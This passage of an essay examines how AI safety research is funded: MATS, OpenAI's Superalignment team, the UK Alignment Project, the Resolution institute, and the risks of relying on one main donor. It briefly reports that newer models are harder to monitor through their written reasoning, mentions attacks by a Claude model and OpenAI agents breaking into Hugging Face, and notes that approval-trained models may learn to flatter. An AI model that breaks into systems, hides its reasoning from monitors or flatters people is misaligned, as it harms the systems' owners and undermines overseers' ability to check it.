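Deep learning, the method behind all of today's leading models, was under-represented among the competition's winners. The organisers had told finalists that requests for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that the small budgets were part of the reason, but never asked the applicants who left.

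### Training new researchers

MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. It began as some Stanford students' side project. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger writes that it grew from a first cohort of five with no permanent full-time staff. MATS now admits between 4% and 7% of applicants, and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

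The 80% figure overstates what MATS has added, because a programme this selective admits people who are able and already keen. The fair comparison is with applicants who narrowly missed a place. If 60% of them also ended up in the field, MATS would have added about 20 people per 100 fellows. Two cohorts of 100 a year would still add 40 people, which is a lot for a field that McAleese estimated at 1,100 full-time equivalents in 2025.

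Berger chose MATS as an example of a small grant that did well, so it does not represent the average grant. He also discloses that his wife works there. Many MATS alumni join the safety teams of the biggest AI companies, so donors are partly paying for training that those companies could afford to provide.

### A team inside OpenAI

In July 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment team under Jan Leike and co-founder Ilya Sutskever. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, and gave them that time to solve the main technical problems of aligning a superintelligent system. OpenAI's managers decided on this support without outside competition and staffed the team with existing researchers and new hires.

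People will one day have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The team's best-known study, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), tested a stand-in for this problem by training GPT-4 on examples labeled by a much weaker model, about as capable as GPT-2. GPT-4 avoided some of the weak model's mistakes. When the researchers also encouraged it to trust its own confident answers, it nearly matched GPT-3.5 on language tasks. The method worked much less well for predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer. The team also launched a $10 million fund for outside researchers, with help from Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google.

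Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team ten months after announcing it. Leike wrote that his researchers had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune, citing unnamed people, reported that the team never received the 20% of computing power it was promised.

OpenAI had alignment researchers before 2023, so some of this work would have happened anyway. Leike went on to lead similar research at Anthropic, so his expertise stayed in the field. The episode is still a good argument for outside funding, because the four-year plan ended in its first year and nobody outside OpenAI could hold the company to its promise.

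### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025. Its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes how projects were selected. Staff assessed every application on criteria including relevance, feasibility and the strength of the team, and shortlisted 101. They helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, then sent the full proposals to expert reviewers and a board. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, and UK AISI can also provide computing power and an alignment researcher to discuss ideas with.

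Many of the winners come from other fields. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford work on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model during training. With today's optimisers, it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions training will reach. With theirs, the solutions follow a known probability distribution, and they will test whether this lets them steer training away from misaligned ones. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying rules and incentives for AI systems, including what a system should remember and forget.

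Grants like these two probably changed what the recipients worked on, since economists have plenty of other subjects to study. The grant to LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit, is less likely to have done so, because LawZero started in 2025 with about $30 million from other donors. The grant was for Scientist AI, a design in which one component proposes hypotheses and another, trained to have as little agency as possible, checks them.

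The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* dates the first awards to February 2026, so it is too early to look for results.

### Resolution's bet on theory

Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder so far, and the institute went from a first conversation to a confirmed grant in six weeks. Of the $160 million grant, $108 million is firm and $52 million depends on hiring and how much computing the institute needs. In all of 2025, Coefficient Giving's technical safety team gave $157 million through more than 200 grants.

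Resolution's founders think AI companies mostly react to problems, training away each fault they find without a principled reason to expect the fix to hold in situations they cannot test. The founders want such reasons, and one source would be a mathematical guarantee about a training method. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person judges. A guarantee would be a proof that, with enough training and data, the chance of unsafe behaviour falls to a tolerable level. The proof would rest on assumptions about training that real models may not meet, and it would be useless if training never reached the safe outcome it describes.

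Resolution therefore combines several theories. Singular learning theory, which studies how a network's solution takes shape during training, might show when to intervene but not what behaviour to aim for, which debate might supply. The institute also plans to have AI systems do much of the research, and to use both proofs and experiments to filter out false progress. Its founders write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", but acknowledge that all their bets could fail and that automation may not work in time.

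Most of Resolution's founders already worked on alignment full-time. Geoffrey Irving, who leads the institute, was chief scientist at AISI, and other founders came from Timaeus, a non-profit that applied singular learning theory to alignment. So at first the grant will mostly add computing power, engineers and daily contact between groups that used to work separately. Resolution also took people from the AISI team that ran the Alignment Project. It admits that it may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers, and it does not plan to train beginners.

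If the full grant paid for 60 people for three years, it would cost about $890,000 per person per year. That is far more than a university would spend, although a large part would go on computing. For the theory of AI goals, the size of the grant matters more than the cost per person. Agent foundations, which has few full-time researchers, is one of the areas that Resolution may take on.

### Whether ambitious research has paid off

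In April 2026 a researcher reviewing the field concluded that its ambitious technical programmes had largely not succeeded. The examples were full explanations of how neural networks work, the Alignment Research Center's attempt to formalise informal arguments about models, singular learning theory, and AI scientists without goals of their own. Work on all of them continued, but none had produced a very large result. The review was one person's quick judgement. Resolution's founders, who have a strong incentive to speak well of theory, nearly agree, writing that no theoretical non-profit has yet affected how companies train their largest models.

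Funders have nevertheless kept backing two of the four. Scientist AI won its grant two months before that review, and singular learning theory got a share of Resolution's money three months after it. Donors who expect superintelligence within a few years cannot easily defend these decisions by saying that theory often takes decades to become useful, though that would be a fair defence in most fields. They have to believe that something has changed, and Resolution says that AI can now help with the mathematics.

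Companies have run the fullest test of an ambitious programme. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to explain its models completely by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. After a complete account proved difficult, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* in December 2026 that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, which Smith and colleagues explained a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

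Anthropic had reasons besides difficulty. Developers often catch bad behaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Companies therefore need ways to examine a model's internal workings directly. They also need to investigate incidents such as the attacks by Mythos 5, where it matters a great deal what the model was "thinking".

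Years of basic research have produced some tools for this. Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its internal activity into readable text, and Lindsey reports that the company now runs monitors based on such tools on its models, though they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. The programme missed its original target but still produced tools that safety teams use. Companies paid for most of it, so it is better evidence about ambitious research than about donations.

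The change also leaves a gap that donors could fill, because the two companies best placed to study how networks function now have fewer researchers doing long-term work on it. But the researchers who stopped had many years of practice and the best access to large models, so a donor who wants to continue their work needs a reason to expect a different outcome.

### The dispute over human feedback

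Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the most widely used method from safety research. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the main model is then trained to produce answers that the second model rates highly. In 2017 Christiano, Leike and other researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, with about 900 comparisons and no formula defining a backflip. Resolution calls it "today's primary alignment technique". Irving helped establish the method, so the institute is not a neutral judge, but companies do use the method very widely.

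Critics object that its main effect was to make AI more useful. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred answers from a small model trained this way to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. ChatGPT, which relied on the method, came out later that year and set off a race between companies. On this view, safety researchers gave the industry its first mass-market product and shortened the time left for their own work.

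Christiano defended the research in 2023. He thought it had sped up AI only modestly, since companies would soon have found other ways to make models useful, and that later alignment methods needed something like it to build on. His first argument reduces the credit safety researchers deserve as well as the blame. If companies would have had the method a year later anyway, safety researchers brought both the better behaviour and the race forward by one year.

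The method made chatbots follow instructions and refuse many harmful requests, which benefits their users. It does much less for the problem that worried Alexander in 2015, because people cannot reliably rate work they don't understand, and a model trained for approval may learn to flatter. Donors therefore should not count the method's commercial success as progress on making superhuman systems safe.

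Donors can take more direct credit for some independent organisations. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI called in METR and Redwood Research, the latter of which is funded by Coefficient Giving. Companies would have had little reason to build up groups like these, whose job is to find fault.

### One main funder

Coefficient Giving supplied about 70% of what the field's main philanthropic donors gave in 2025, and it is still expected to supply over half in 2026. Most of its money comes through Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures. In early 2025 Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated that many organisations in the field relied on this one source for around 80% of their budgets.

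When one funder dominates a field, its mistakes affect the whole field. Suppose a careful funder wrongly rejects 30% of good proposals. If a second funder with the same budget and error rate judges independently, both will reject only 9% of them. If the second funder relies on the same advisers and makes the same decisions, the figure stays at 30%. Another donor therefore helps most when it judges proposals differently from the dominant funder.

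When so much of a field's money comes from one source, a single decision can leave a subject neglected. According to Todd, Good Ventures had stopped funding several kinds of work by January 2025, including organisations linked to the community around LessWrong and MIRI, the oldest institute working on the theory of AI goals. Good Ventures may have been right in each case.

Coefficient Giving raised more than $200 million across all its causes in 2025 from donors other than Good Ventures, over twice as much as the year before. This protects grantees if Good Ventures loses interest, but it does less to widen the range of opinion because the same staff recommend the grants.

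### Thirty to sixty grantmakers

In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimated that 30 to 60 people in the world work full-time on finding and assessing AI safety grants. He spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it. Counting programme leaders and advisers would raise it to between 70 and 90. If the lower range is right and donors give $1.8 billion in 2026, each grantmaker would be responsible for an average of $30 million to $60 million.

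Hazell, who worked at Coefficient Giving for two and a half years, regularly saw proposals that seemed good enough to fund delayed too long or rejected, mostly because nobody had time to assess them properly. He was trying to persuade readers to become grantmakers, and he admits that many of his best examples of successful grants are too sensitive to publish.

Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, agreed that a shortage of staff had held back its giving. But when his team looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start. Both could be true if many of the best projects don't exist until a grantmaker persuades someone to start them. In that case, hiring people who can find founders would help more than hiring people to read applications faster.

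Very large grants save staff time, but they concentrate risk. If Resolution fails, it will waste far more money than any one of the technical team's 200 grants from the previous year could have.

### Money from AI companies

AI companies give some of the money directly. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business are also backers. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the company's gift did not affect the selection process and paid for more projects that reviewers had already vetted. That is a good safeguard for the first round, but in later rounds a fund that wants the gift renewed has a reason to avoid annoying the company, even if nobody there asks for anything.

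Company shares are a larger source of dependence. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on the stock-market value of the companies being scrutinized. Berger expects wealth from AI to add about $40 billion a year to American giving for all causes if both Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Anthropic has now listed, and its founders' pledge was worth $112 billion at the listing price.

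Suppose a foundation holds $10 billion of Anthropic shares and pays for an institute that tests Claude. If the institute publishes a damaging report and the share price falls by 5%, the foundation loses $500 million, probably far more than it ever gave the institute. Even if the foundation's staff never interfered with the institute's work, they might hesitate before funding the next test.

Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. KQED reports that he and Tuna moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally. The couple have not disclosed which non-profit holds the stake, and it is unclear how far their future giving will depend on Anthropic's share price. Anthropic also matches its employees' gifts of shares with shares of its own, so a charity that keeps the shares becomes a part-owner.

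People move between funders and companies too. Dario Amodei helped Open Philanthropy review the 2015 applications, six years before he co-founded Anthropic. After almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2025) announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he would help design Claude's character. Such moves bring expertise to both sides, and none of the examples shows that a donor softened a finding. But a grantmaker may be judging research on a former colleague's or future employer's product.

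The link to share prices helps if AI advances faster than expected, because the shares will probably rise and give donors more to spend as the danger grows. But a serious accident could make the shares crash and cut the budgets of the groups that should investigate it.

### Proposed remedies

Hazell's remedy is to recruit more grantmakers. He thinks this would also bring in more money, because donors give more readily when somebody skilled can check the projects. But the people best at judging research are often also the best at doing it, so each new grantmaker may leave the field with one fewer researcher.

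Coefficient Giving is also trying to create more projects to fund. In September 2026 it opened *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders of ambitious safety organisations. Berger warns that such work takes far more staff time per dollar at first, and he would accept slower growth in 2026 to get stronger organisations later. New institutes also compete with Resolution for the same few experienced researchers.

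Regranting, in which a funder gives someone else money to distribute, can bring in different opinions more quickly. Resolution has a small regranting budget and plans to support alignment research elsewhere. Its choices will add most if they differ from Coefficient Giving's, but that is hard to guarantee when Coefficient Giving supplies all the money. Berger also doubts that regranting saves effort, because it often just moves the assessors from the funder's payroll to the grantee's.

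Anthropic has 5,300 employees, many of whom will become millionaires, and donations from them could reduce the dominance of one funder. However, these donors may hold similar views about AI, and they own shares in the company whose models most need checking. Such a donor could irrevocably give several years of funding in advance to an institute that chooses its own projects. Selling the shares first would protect the institute from a crash in their price, but would give up any later gains. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

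Governments can pay for research without owning shares in AI companies, and the Alignment Project shows that they can attract able people from other fields. But public funding is still small. The project's £27 million, including what the companies gave, is less than a quarter of Resolution's grant.

Better records would help with all of these choices. A funder could publish what each grant was meant to achieve, pay outsiders to check three years later whether it did, and track the applicants it narrowly rejected as well as those it chose. This would cost little compared with the grants. The first results would come in 2029 or 2030, by which time donors will have committed most of the money now expected.
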